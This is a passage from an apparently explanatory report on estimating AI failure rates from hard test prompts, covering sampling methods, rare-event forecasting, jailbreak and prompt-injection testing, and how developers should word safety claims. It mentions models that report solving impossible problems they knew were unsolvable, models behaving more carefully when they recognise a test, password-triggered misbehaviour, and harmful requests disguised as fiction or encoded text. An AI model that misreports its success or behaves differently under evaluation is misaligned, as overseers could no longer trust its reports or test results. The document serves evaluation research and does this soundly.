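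Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% and miscounted objects 23%. Reasoning longer before answering helped much less with pictures than with text. A prompt set without pictures would miss most of these failures, however difficult its questions were.

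### Small changes in wording

A 5 mm balloon usually behaves like something between a 4 mm and a 6 mm one. But a model may get one prompt right and another wrong even when the two mean the same thing, which should make them more alike than balloons of different sizes.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates the effect of wording from the randomness in a model's answers. Four models answered about 400 questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times each. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers to different wordings of a question were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. On one set of questions about common misconceptions, the small model Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness in 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of rewordings. All four models were small or old by late 2026, so the effects may differ in size for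 current models.

Stronger models follow instructions more consistently across similar prompts. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with the share of instructions a model follows in all ten similar prompts in a set. For instructions about the number of words in an answer, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0% and Qwen3-32B from 83.1% to 40.0%. Simple formatting instructions, such as adding a postscript, caused much smaller drops.

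These results also give some support to ranking. If GPT-5 had failed independently on 4% of all prompts, it would have passed all ten versions of an instruction only 66% of the time. The actual figure was 88%, which suggests that its failures cluster on certain instructions and that some are therefore harder than others. A developer can find the harder ones, but only by trying several versions of each instruction.

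Ranking prompts by difficulty also requires trying each version more than once. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models answered 226 questions about four decades of satellite images in three separate passes. Each of the six leading models answered 11 to 28 questions (5% to 12%) correctly in some passes but not others. A model that fails a prompt 30% of the time will pass it on a single trial 70% of the time, so one attempt per prompt gives a poor ranking. Two models with similar scores on one run can also differ in how consistently they succeed. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), the first-run scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol on 25 engineering problems were close enough for their margins of error to overlap. Over three runs, Astra solved all 25 problems every time, while Sol solved only 16 in all three.

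Some failures have little to do with the question. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models three times each as tools for automating medical assessments. Several models were almost perfectly accurate whenever they completed the task but failed outright on another run. Ranking the questions by difficulty would not have predicted those failures.

### Many kinds of difficulty

The catheter family had two design factors, whereas Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, use 18 scales to describe what a text question demands. The scales run from 0 to 5 and above, and cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, as well as knowledge of different fields, how unusual the question is, and how much material it contains. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five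 people on a sample.

With so many scales, most prompts may have no clear order. One prompt is harder than another in every respect only if it is at least as demanding on all 18 scales. If the scales were independent and no two prompts ever tied, only one pair in 131,072 could be ordered this way. Real scales are correlated and many prompts score zero on several of them, so more pairs can be ordered, but pairs with no clear order are still easy to find. For example, a set of graduate science questions needs less reasoning but more knowledge than the easier half of a set of Olympiad mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scored 59.1% on the science questions and 61.8% on the mathematics problems. Bracketing would not help either, because a family with 18 factors has 262,144 corners.

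Item response theory, a method from educational testing, tries to reduce difficulty to fewer numbers. It estimates the ability of each test taker and the properties of each question from a table of who answered what correctly. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the model, b the difficulty of the question, and a how sharply success rises with ability. If a is the same for every question, the questions have the same order for every model, and a question with a higher b always fails more often. Dominance then holds exactly. If a varies, the order can reverse. Take an easy question with b = 0 and a = 0.5, and a hard one with b = 2 and a = 3:

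| Ability of the model (θ) | Failure rate on the easy question | Failure rate on the hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 95% |
| 2 | 27% | 50% |
| 3 | 18% | 5% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.2% |

The weaker models fail more often on the question labeled hard than on the one labeled easy. The strongest model almost always solves the hard question but fails on the easy one 12% of the time. A developer that ranked the two questions using weak models would pick the wrong worst case for its strong model.

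The method can detect such reversals if enough models have answered the questions. But Zhou and colleagues point out that its estimates depend on which models and questions are in the pool, and that most versions cannot rate a new prompt until models have answered it. The second limitation matters because users send new prompts all the time.

### Where difficulty scales predict success

Ratings of what a question demands predict quite well whether a model will succeed on a new prompt. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They scored each program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

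| Questions to predict | Score |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 |
| Questions from whole benchmarks left out of the training data | 0.75 |

A model's overall accuracy, the usual figure in a benchmark report, scores only 0.5 here because it assigns every question the same chance of success. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same work, reports that about 88% of the predictions were correct for models such as GPT-4o. The ratings also explain large gaps between tests with similar names. The DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on school mathematics problems but 13.3% on the harder half of the Olympiad set, whose problems demand far more reasoning.

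The predictions are weakest for reasoning models, where developers today would most need them. In the preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the prediction score on left-out benchmarks fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. One reason is that the collection contained too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models.

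A score below 1 does not disprove dominance, because if a model fails at random on some questions, even someone who knew every failure rate exactly could not predict every answer. Errors on easy questions are more informative. GPT-4o gave wrong answers 1% to 5% of the time on four benchmarks with uniformly low demands. Some of these apparent errors may be due to mistakes in the answer key, but anyone claiming a very low failure rate has to account for the rest.

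A developer can make a stronger argument within a narrow family of tasks, especially if the easier task is part of the harder one. Suppose a prompt contains ten additions and the model passes only if all ten are right. The prompt must then fail at least as often as each addition in it. If the model gets each addition wrong 0.5% of the time, independently, the prompt fails 4.9% of the time. This kind of difficulty is useful for a worst-case test because the ranking follows from the scoring rule, although Zhou and colleagues treat it as a distraction because it requires no new skill. The developer still has to assume that the model handles an addition on its own at least as well as one among ten.

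The next best case is a prompt with fixed wording and one varying factor. An accounting firm might use the same instruction for every invoice, with only the number of lines changing. It could measure the failure rate at several lengths, as an implant maker does when it tests rods in 5 cm steps, and then test mainly the longest invoices. If the failure rate rises steadily with length, a pass on the longest invoices is reasonable evidence about shorter ones with the same layout, but not about an invoice in another language or a photograph of a crumpled one.

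### Whether one model's hard prompts are hard for another

Developers often reuse hard prompts that other models failed. This works to the extent that models share weaknesses, and there is some evidence that they do. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families failed on the same few hardest questions and gave identical wrong answers. The errors were concentrated in questions that require reasoning with probabilities or involve knowledge that is still changing. Shared training data could explain the shared errors, though the study could not establish the cause. Some agreement would also occur by chance, since two models that each pick a wrong answer at random on a four-option question will pick the same one a third of the time.

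Other weaknesses depend on how developers built the model. In the 2026 study of demand scales, large models did best on knowledge, while reasoning models gained most on logic, quantitative problems, and questions about what other people think. An obscure fact may therefore be harder for a small reasoning model than for a large model without reasoning, while a logic puzzle may be harder for the large model. A set of hard prompts drawn from only one of these models would miss the prompts that are hardest for the other.

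A developer can check how well a difficulty ranking transfers between models before relying on it. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty by the results of eight reference models, then splits the models into two groups of four and compares the groups' rankings. If the rankings differ on which problems are hardest, there is little reason to expect either to hold for a ninth model. Close agreement would suggest that the ranking transfers, but mainly to models that resemble the original eight.

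### Disguised requests and ordinary failures

Safety testers often make a prompt hard by disguising a harmful request, for instance as a scene in a novel or as encoded text. The developer can come closer to explaining why these prompts are difficult, because the disguise makes the harm harder to recognise. A model that refuses the disguised request will therefore probably refuse the same request in plain words.

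As an exception, a disguised request can be an easier test than a plain one. A model may refuse a coded message because the code looks suspicious, then answer the same question when someone asks it politely in plain English. The developer can check for this with little effort by testing each request both ways several times.

Even if the order holds for every request on the list, it covers only one kind of failure, helping with something harmful. Most users never send such a request, and a model can fail them in other ways. In the study of impossible engineering problems, none of which were disguised, models could notice that a problem had no solution and still report that they had solved it. An engineer who relied on such a report could build something unsafe, and could not have foreseen the false report from the model's record of refusing requests for weapons.

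One stent size can be the worst for fatigue and another the worst for radial strength. An AI developer likewise needs a separate ranking of prompts for each kind of failure. The worst prompts are disguised requests when testing for harmful help, unsolvable tasks when testing for false reports of success, and crowded pictures when testing for miscounting. For some failures, such as bad medical advice in response to an ordinary question, the developer may not know which prompts are the worst.

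### How a hard-prompt set goes out of date

An obvious way to fix a model's failures is to train it on the prompts that caused them. The model may then pass those prompts because it has learned the answers, even though the underlying weakness remains. Suppose a model miscounts objects in 10% of crowded pictures, and its developer trains it on 200 pictures that it got wrong. It may now get all 200 right and still miscount 10% of new ones. The training has turned a hard set into some of the easiest material the model will see. Hamlet and Taylor made the same objection to release tests assembled from old debugging tests.

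Published questions can get into a model's training data even if nobody deliberately trains on them. Kelly and colleagues therefore keep 432 of their 544 prompts private. Google is also running a public contest until 15 December 2026 to find new everyday questions that models get wrong. If a model passes the original prompts but fails new close variants, it has probably memorised the answers.

Hard sets of prompts also become easier as models improve. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the makers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). By January 2026 the top score was 38.3%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), which argues that the exam has become a target for developers to optimise against. Live Science's *Acing this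 new AI exam* reported a best score of 48.4% by 12 February. The scores alone do not show how much of the rise came from greater ability and how much from preparation for the test.

When a developer replaces the model, the worst prompts may change even if the overall score hardly does. In *EarthRecord*, GPT-6 Sol was right in all three passes on 190 of the 226 questions, and the later GPT-6.1 Sol on 184. But GPT-6 Sol was wrong in all three passes on only 16 questions, compared with 31 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A hard-prompt set made up of those 16 questions would therefore have left out at least 15 that the later version always failed. GPT-6 Sol answered each of the omitted questions correctly at least once, though it may have got some of them right only by luck.

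Running each version once is not enough to detect such changes. In the study of engineering problems, two gaps appeared between versions of a model, but only one was confirmed when the comparisons were repeated about a day later. After replacing a model, a developer can keep the old set to check that old failures have not returned. To find the new model's worst prompts, the developer has to search again, with several attempts at each prompt and some easy prompts among the hard ones.

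## From hard-prompt results to a failure rate in use

The prompts that a developer considers hard may not be the ones its model fails most often, so results on them do not directly give a failure rate in use. Developers usually publish such results with only a warning. OpenAI has also begun to estimate failure rates in use by a separate method.

### Two kinds of test in OpenAI's reports

A system card describes a developer's tests and safeguards for a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results on a set of conversations that resemble difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built the set around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, because scores on its earlier tests had become too high to show progress. It warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic", and gives similar warnings about its tests for users under 18 and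 a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its refusal training.

The jailbreak test also shows how the choice of prompts can distort a comparison between models. AI attackers wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to refuse less often than Astra. Some of Astra's lead may therefore come from facing attacks designed for other models. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data.

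OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has figures for both kinds of test on one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. To estimate the failure rate in use, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and had Sol write a new final answer to each. An automatic grader then counted the answers that broke OpenAI's content rules.

| Hard-prompt category | Failures on hard prompts | Closest category in simulated traffic | Failures in simulated traffic |
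|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.2% | Sexual content | 0.07% |
| Self-harm | 5.5% | Mental health | 0.02% |
| Hate and harassment | 1.8% | Harassment | 0.0086% |

The categories in the last two rows match only roughly. For sexual content, the rate on hard prompts is about 74 times the rate in simulated traffic.

This gap does not prove that the hard prompts are harder than ordinary prompts on the same subject. The hard-prompt figure is a share of conversations chosen to test the rule on sexual content, while the traffic figure is a share of all answers, including those about spreadsheets and recipes. If only 1% of real conversations tested that rule, and all the failures occurred in them, Sol would fail in 7% of those conversations, more often than on the hard set.

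The two rates can also move in opposite directions. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the failure rate on the hard sexual-content prompts fell from 5.6% to 5.2%, but the simulated rate in use rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. A developer that assumed a constant ratio between the two rates would have predicted about 0.046% for Sol. The small improvement on the hard set may be due to chance, but the hard-set results still did not predict the increase in the simulated rate.

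OpenAI checked the simulation by simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations and comparing the results with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2, so a forecast of 8.6 failures per 100,000 answers would correspond to a real rate of about 7 to 10. The sample leaves out conversations that contain images and those of users who do not share their data for model improvement. The simulation also replays what people wrote to GPT-5.5, so it cannot show how they would respond to Sol. Both tests measure the model without the extra safeguards that OpenAI adds in production, so neither gives the rate at which users receive disallowed answers.

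Simulating traffic also requires large samples. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 8.6 per 100,000, a developer needs about 35,000 conversations without a failure. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Even with no flags, 54,000 tasks would only show, at the same confidence, that the rate was below about 5.6 per 100,000.

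Anthropic reports results for harmful and benign requests separately. Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and refused benign requests less often than most recent models. Calculating an overall failure rate would also require knowing how often users make each kind of request.

All these tests rely on the model behaving the same way in a test as in use. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested) in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low, however well the developer chose the prompts. Prompts taken from real conversations should be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, but a simulated computer environment may still reveal that it is a test.

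### Assuming that ordinary prompts are easier on average

The dominance assumption would carry a result on hard prompts over to ordinary use. In its strict form it covers every prompt, which is hard to believe when difficulty orders prompts so poorly. A claim about the average failure rate in use needs much less. With u(x) and p(x) as the usage share and failure probability of prompt x, and H as the average failure rate on the hard set, the developer has to assume only that

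Σ u(x) p(x) ≤ H

This allows for an easy prompt that always fails, as long as few people send it. OpenAI's figures are consistent with the weaker assumption for the three categories above, if the simulation is roughly right.

Training the model on the hard set can break this inequality. If training cuts the failure rate on the hard prompts from 5% to 0.01% but leaves the rate in use at 0.07%, the hard-prompt rate is no longer an upper bound on the rate in use.

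A developer could check the inequality with a random sample of traffic. But confirming that the rate in use is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 random prompts without a failure, and that sample would establish the bound without the hard set.

### Weighting the results

A developer that knows how the test prompts relate to traffic can do without dominance. In stratified sampling, it divides all traffic into parts, draws prompts at random from each part, and weights the results by each part's share of use. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts prompts, labels a share W of traffic as risky because it touches on dangerous subjects. If f is the observed failure rate among the sampled risky prompts and g the rate among the sampled ordinary ones, the estimated rate in use is

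W × f + (1 − W) × g

Suppose that 1% of traffic is risky, and that the model fails on 5% of risky prompts and on one ordinary prompt in 100,000. The failure rate in use is then 0.051%. If the developer tests 3,000 prompts of each kind, it should see about 150 failures, nearly all on risky prompts. Dividing 150 by 6,000 would give a failure rate of 2.5%, almost 50 times too high. The developer can correct this by weighting the failure rate for each kind of prompt by its share of traffic.

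Stratified sampling is also more precise here. With r and s as the true failure rates on the risky and ordinary parts, and n prompts from each, the standard error of the weighted estimate is

√( W² r(1 − r)/n + (1 − W)² s(1 − s)/n )

In the example, this figure is 0.007%, compared with 0.029% for 6,000 prompts drawn at random from all traffic. Such a random sample would need about 105,000 prompts to reach 0.007%.

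The estimate can be valid even if the classifier is inaccurate. If the classifier labels a dangerous prompt as ordinary, the developer can still draw that prompt at random from the ordinary part. Poor labels only make the method less efficient. The share W has to be right, but a developer can measure it by running the classifier on a large sample of traffic.

Importance sampling extends this idea to individual prompts. The developer draws test prompts from any distribution q(x) that it likes and multiplies each result by u(x)/q(x), because

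Σ u(x) p(x) = Σ q(x) × [u(x)/q(x)] × p(x)

A prompt that is 1,000 times as common in the test as in use therefore gets a weight of one thousandth. The equation holds only if q(x) is above zero for every prompt that users send and that the model can fail on.

Large weights make the estimate unreliable. Suppose a kind of prompt makes up 1% of use but only 0.01% of the test distribution, and the model always fails on it. Each such failure has a weight of 100, but a test of 6,000 prompts has a 55% chance of including no prompts of this kind. The developer would then estimate that these prompts add nothing to the failure rate, when they add one percentage point.

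When no prompt fails, the failure rate in use is at most M times the bound for the test distribution, where M is the largest weight u(x)/q(x). A developer can keep M at 2 or less by drawing each test prompt from ordinary traffic with probability one half and from a distribution of hard prompts otherwise. With 6,000 passes, the bound in use is 2 × 0.05%, or 0.10%. The 3,000 or so traffic prompts would give about the same bound on their own, so without dominance the hard prompts do not tighten it.

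Hand-written prompts have no usable weights, because nobody can say how likely a tester was to write a particular sentence, q(x), or how often users will send exactly that sentence, u(x). A developer can sort the prompts into topics and weight each topic by its share of traffic, but the result is still an average over what the testers wrote. If they wrote the trickiest medical questions they could think of, those questions are not typical of medical traffic, even when weighted by its share.

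### Importance sampling on small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested these methods where they could measure the true probabilities. They used three very small language models and eight artificial input distributions, such as strings of random English words. A "failure" meant that the model gave one particular token, a word or piece of a word, the highest probability of coming next. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and distribution, then picked target tokens with failure probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

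Each method had a budget of 65,536 model runs, too few for random sampling to find most of the targets even once. Wu and Hilton compared two approaches:

| Approach | How it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Uses the model's gradients, which show how changing a token would affect the output, to search for inputs that produce the target, then reweights the results | The search finds no such input |
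| Activation extrapolation | Fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values or output scores on random inputs, then calculates how often they would produce the target | The fitted distribution is wrong in the tail |

One of the two importance sampling designs works better than the other when the tokens in an input interact. It takes a random walk through the inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score. The more elaborate extrapolation method splits each set of internal values into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

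Importance sampling generally gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by the ratio R of the true probability to the estimated one, with a penalty of

R − ln R − 1

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high receives 1.4, so the score penalises false reassurance more heavily. Each method's raw estimates were also rescaled to minimise the penalty, which a developer could not do without known probabilities to calibrate against.

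The set-up was also unusually convenient. Wu and Hilton had specified the input distribution themselves, so they could calculate the probability of any input, but no developer has a formula for what its users will type. The failure was easy to define, whereas a developer that wants to count dangerous medical advice needs a grader that can recognise it.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation despite its weaker results, because it does not need an example of the failure. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret password, a search that never finds the password will estimate the probability of misbehavior as zero.

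*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that searching for inputs often fails on the rarest targets, and the estimates then fall to zero. It also finds that the method that recombines internal values has a weakness, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. In practice, this mainly led to overestimates for rare events.

The paper's alternative breaks a rare event into stages, using a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. The developer estimates how often the score passes a first level, then how often inputs above that level pass a second, and so on, and multiplies the results. If six stages each have a 10% chance, the final event has a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 independent inputs per stage, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate, whereas 6,000 ordinary random inputs would have a 99.4%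 chance of missing the event. But the developer must be able to generate new inputs above each level, and the method would miss a failure that occurs without any rise in the score.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

A statistical model of the tail uses the prompts that nearly failed to predict how often other prompts will fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A single refusal is consistent with a chance of one in ten or one in a million. Measuring that chance gives more information than recording a pass, just as measuring a balloon's burst pressure gives more information than recording that it passed a pressure test.

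A model computes a probability for each token it might write next, so a researcher can calculate the chance of one specific harmful answer without sampling millions of answers. Jones and colleagues mostly used shortcuts like this, although one specific answer may poorly represent everything harmful the model could write. They also ran a slower check that sampled whole answers and looked for a key term.

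Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. It is roughly the worst value to expect among n prompts. The method assumes that in the tail

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the researcher fits to the ten highest values in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Suppose Q is one in a million at n = 100 and one in 10,000 at n = 1,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, and the model assumes that it will shrink by the same factor with every further tenfold increase:

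| Number of prompts | Worst elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A developer that tried 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no failure, but the forecast shows that much worse prompts are likely at a larger scale. The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the true value at 1,000 prompts were 0.005% instead of 0.01%, the forecast at 100,000 would fall from 1.7% to 0.6%.

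To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Across these settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That share rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000.

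The forecasts' average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A 34% rate is good for a forecast but far above the 5% allowed for an upper bound at 95% confidence. A developer can use such a forecast to decide where to look for problems, but should not present it as an upper bound.

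The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. This was true by design in the misuse tests, because one program generated all the prompts. A developer that fits the curve to its own hard prompts learns how bad the worst of a million similar prompts would be, but nothing about other kinds of prompts that its users send.

### Attackers who adapt

For people who ask for recipes or help with spreadsheets, the usage distribution u(x) changes slowly and depends little on which prompts the model fails. An adaptive attacker tries a prompt, reads the answer, changes the prompt and tries again. Once a prompt works, the attacker can repeat it and share it.

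Suppose a model fails on exactly one of a billion possible attack prompts. Attackers who picked prompts at random would succeed one time in a billion. But if one attacker finds the working prompt and posts it online, everyone who copies it succeeds. When the developer blocks that prompt, attackers look for another. How often each prompt is used therefore depends on where the model fails and how the developer responds, so an average failure rate that gives each prompt a fixed weight can't describe the risk. A developer can still count last month's successful attacks, but that count depends on who was attacking and what they knew at the time.

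An attacker who can keep trying is much more likely to succeed at least once than on any single attempt, even without learning from failures. If each attempt independently has a 0.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 39% over 1,000 attempts and 92% over 5,000.

The same arithmetic applies to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 19% chance of at least one success against Astra in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, since some targets may resist every attack while others fail after a few, so the per-attempt average is not enough to calculate a persistent attacker's chance of success.

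For its jailbreak tests with adaptive attackers, OpenAI therefore reports results by the number of attempts. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measure is more useful, but it applies only to the attackers in the test. A better attacker, or one who can practice on another company's model, may need fewer attempts.

A developer can also report how much effort it put into looking for failures. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. An unsuccessful search of that size is evidence that such prompts are hard to find by that method, but it does not bound a failure rate, and the evidence no longer applies once the model changes. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found weaker jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 than in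 its predecessor and adjusted the point at which the new models refuse high-risk requests.

### Three ways to use 6,000 prompts

Suppose a developer can test 6,000 prompts, once each, and 1% of its traffic is risky. It can write 6,000 hard prompts by hand, draw 6,000 at random from traffic, or draw 3,000 at random from the risky part and 3,000 from the rest. In each case the model passes every prompt. The table gives the upper 95% confidence bounds.

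| Plan | Bound on the hand-written set | Bound on risky traffic | Bound on all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 hard prompts written by hand | 0.05% | None without dominance | None without dominance |
| 6,000 random prompts | | About 4.9% | 0.05% |
| 3,000 random prompts from each part | | About 0.12% | About 0.12% |

The bound for the hand-written set comes from the success-run formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/6000). The testers did not draw these prompts at random, so the only randomness is in the model's answers. If the average failure probability over these 6,000 prompts were above 0.05%, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The bound therefore applies to running the same set again. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, its failure rate on the set is known to be zero.

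With 6,000 random prompts, the same formula bounds the failure rate across all traffic of the kind the developer sampled. Only about 60 of those prompts will be risky, and if the model passes all 60, the bound on its failure rate for risky prompts is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. The sample will usually contain between 45 and 75 risky prompts, so the bound will usually fall between 6.4% and 3.9%. A model that gave dangerous help on one risky prompt in 50 would have a 30% chance of passing all 60.

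Dividing the prompts equally gives 3,000 passes on each part. The developer is now making two claims, so it can set each at 97.5% confidence to keep the chance that either is wrong within 5%. The bound on each part is then 1 − 0.025^(1/3000), or 0.12%. If neither part fails more often than that, the average over both cannot either. (The developer could use 0.10% for both parts if it committed in advance to making no claim at all unless all 6,000 prompts passed.)

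Compared with random sampling, the divided plan makes the bound on all traffic about two and a half times looser and the bound on risky traffic about 40 times tighter. If the risky share rises from 1% to 10% while the prompts within each part stay similar, the divided plan's bound on all traffic stays at 0.12%, because the bound is the same on both parts. The random plan's bound on all traffic rises from 0.05% to about 0.49%.

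The split does not have to be equal. With 1,000 risky and 5,000 ordinary prompts, the bounds would be 0.37% on the risky part and 0.08% overall. A developer should put more prompts in the risky part if it worries mainly about rare but serious harm, and fewer if it worries about everyday errors.

All these bounds assume the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the developer must divide each bound by 0.8, which raises 0.05% to 0.06% and 0.12% to 0.15%. None of the plans covers adaptive attackers, even if some of the sampled conversations came from people trying to break the model.

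### How to word the claim

The wording should name the prompts, the confidence level and the limits of the result. For the hand-written set, the developer could write:

> "Our testers wrote 6,000 prompts to be difficult, and the model passed all of them. With 95% confidence, its average failure rate on repeated runs of this set is below 0.05%. We have not estimated its failure rate in ordinary use."

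A developer that wants to assume dominance should put the assumption in the claim itself:

> "We assume, for the reasons below, that the model fails no more often on ordinary traffic, on average, than on these prompts. If so, its failure rate in use is also below 0.05%."

For the random sample:

> "We drew 6,000 prompts at random from our October traffic, and the model passed all of them. With 95% confidence, it fails on fewer than 0.05% of prompts from that traffic. The sample included 60 risky prompts, so the bound for risky traffic alone is 4.9%."

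For the divided sample:

> "We divided our October traffic into risky and ordinary prompts and drew 3,000 at random from each part. The model passed all of them. We are 95% confident that the failure rates in both parts are at most 0.123%, and therefore that the overall rate is too."

A claim about attackers needs a different form, without a rate in use:

> "The attackers described below had 200 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests and could adapt to the model's answers. They obtained harmful help with none of the 50, but other attackers may succeed."

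### Questions for a reviewer

- What does the rate count: answers, conversations, tasks or users?
- Who chose the prompts, and by what rule? Could the developer have calculated each prompt's chance of selection before the test?
- Which dates, products and users did the traffic sample cover, and whom did it leave out?
- Did many of the prompts come from the same few users or templates? If so, 6,000 prompts carry less information than 6,000 independent ones.
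- Did the developer train the model on these prompts or on close variants, or use the results to choose between versions of the model?
- Did the developer fix the number of prompts in advance? Did it drop, replace or rerun any that failed?
- Did the test use the same settings, tools and safeguards as the product?
- What share of known failures does the grader catch?
- Did the developer check for signs that the model recognised the test?
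- If the claim goes beyond the prompts that the developer sampled, which assumption carries it, and what result would have shown that assumption to be false?
- If the developer weighted the results, where did the weights come from, and how large is the largest?
- If the number is a forecast, how often were earlier forecasts by the same method too low?
- Does the claim cover attackers? If so, how skilled were they, how many attempts did they have, and could they adapt?
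- Which changes to the model, the product or its users would require a new test?
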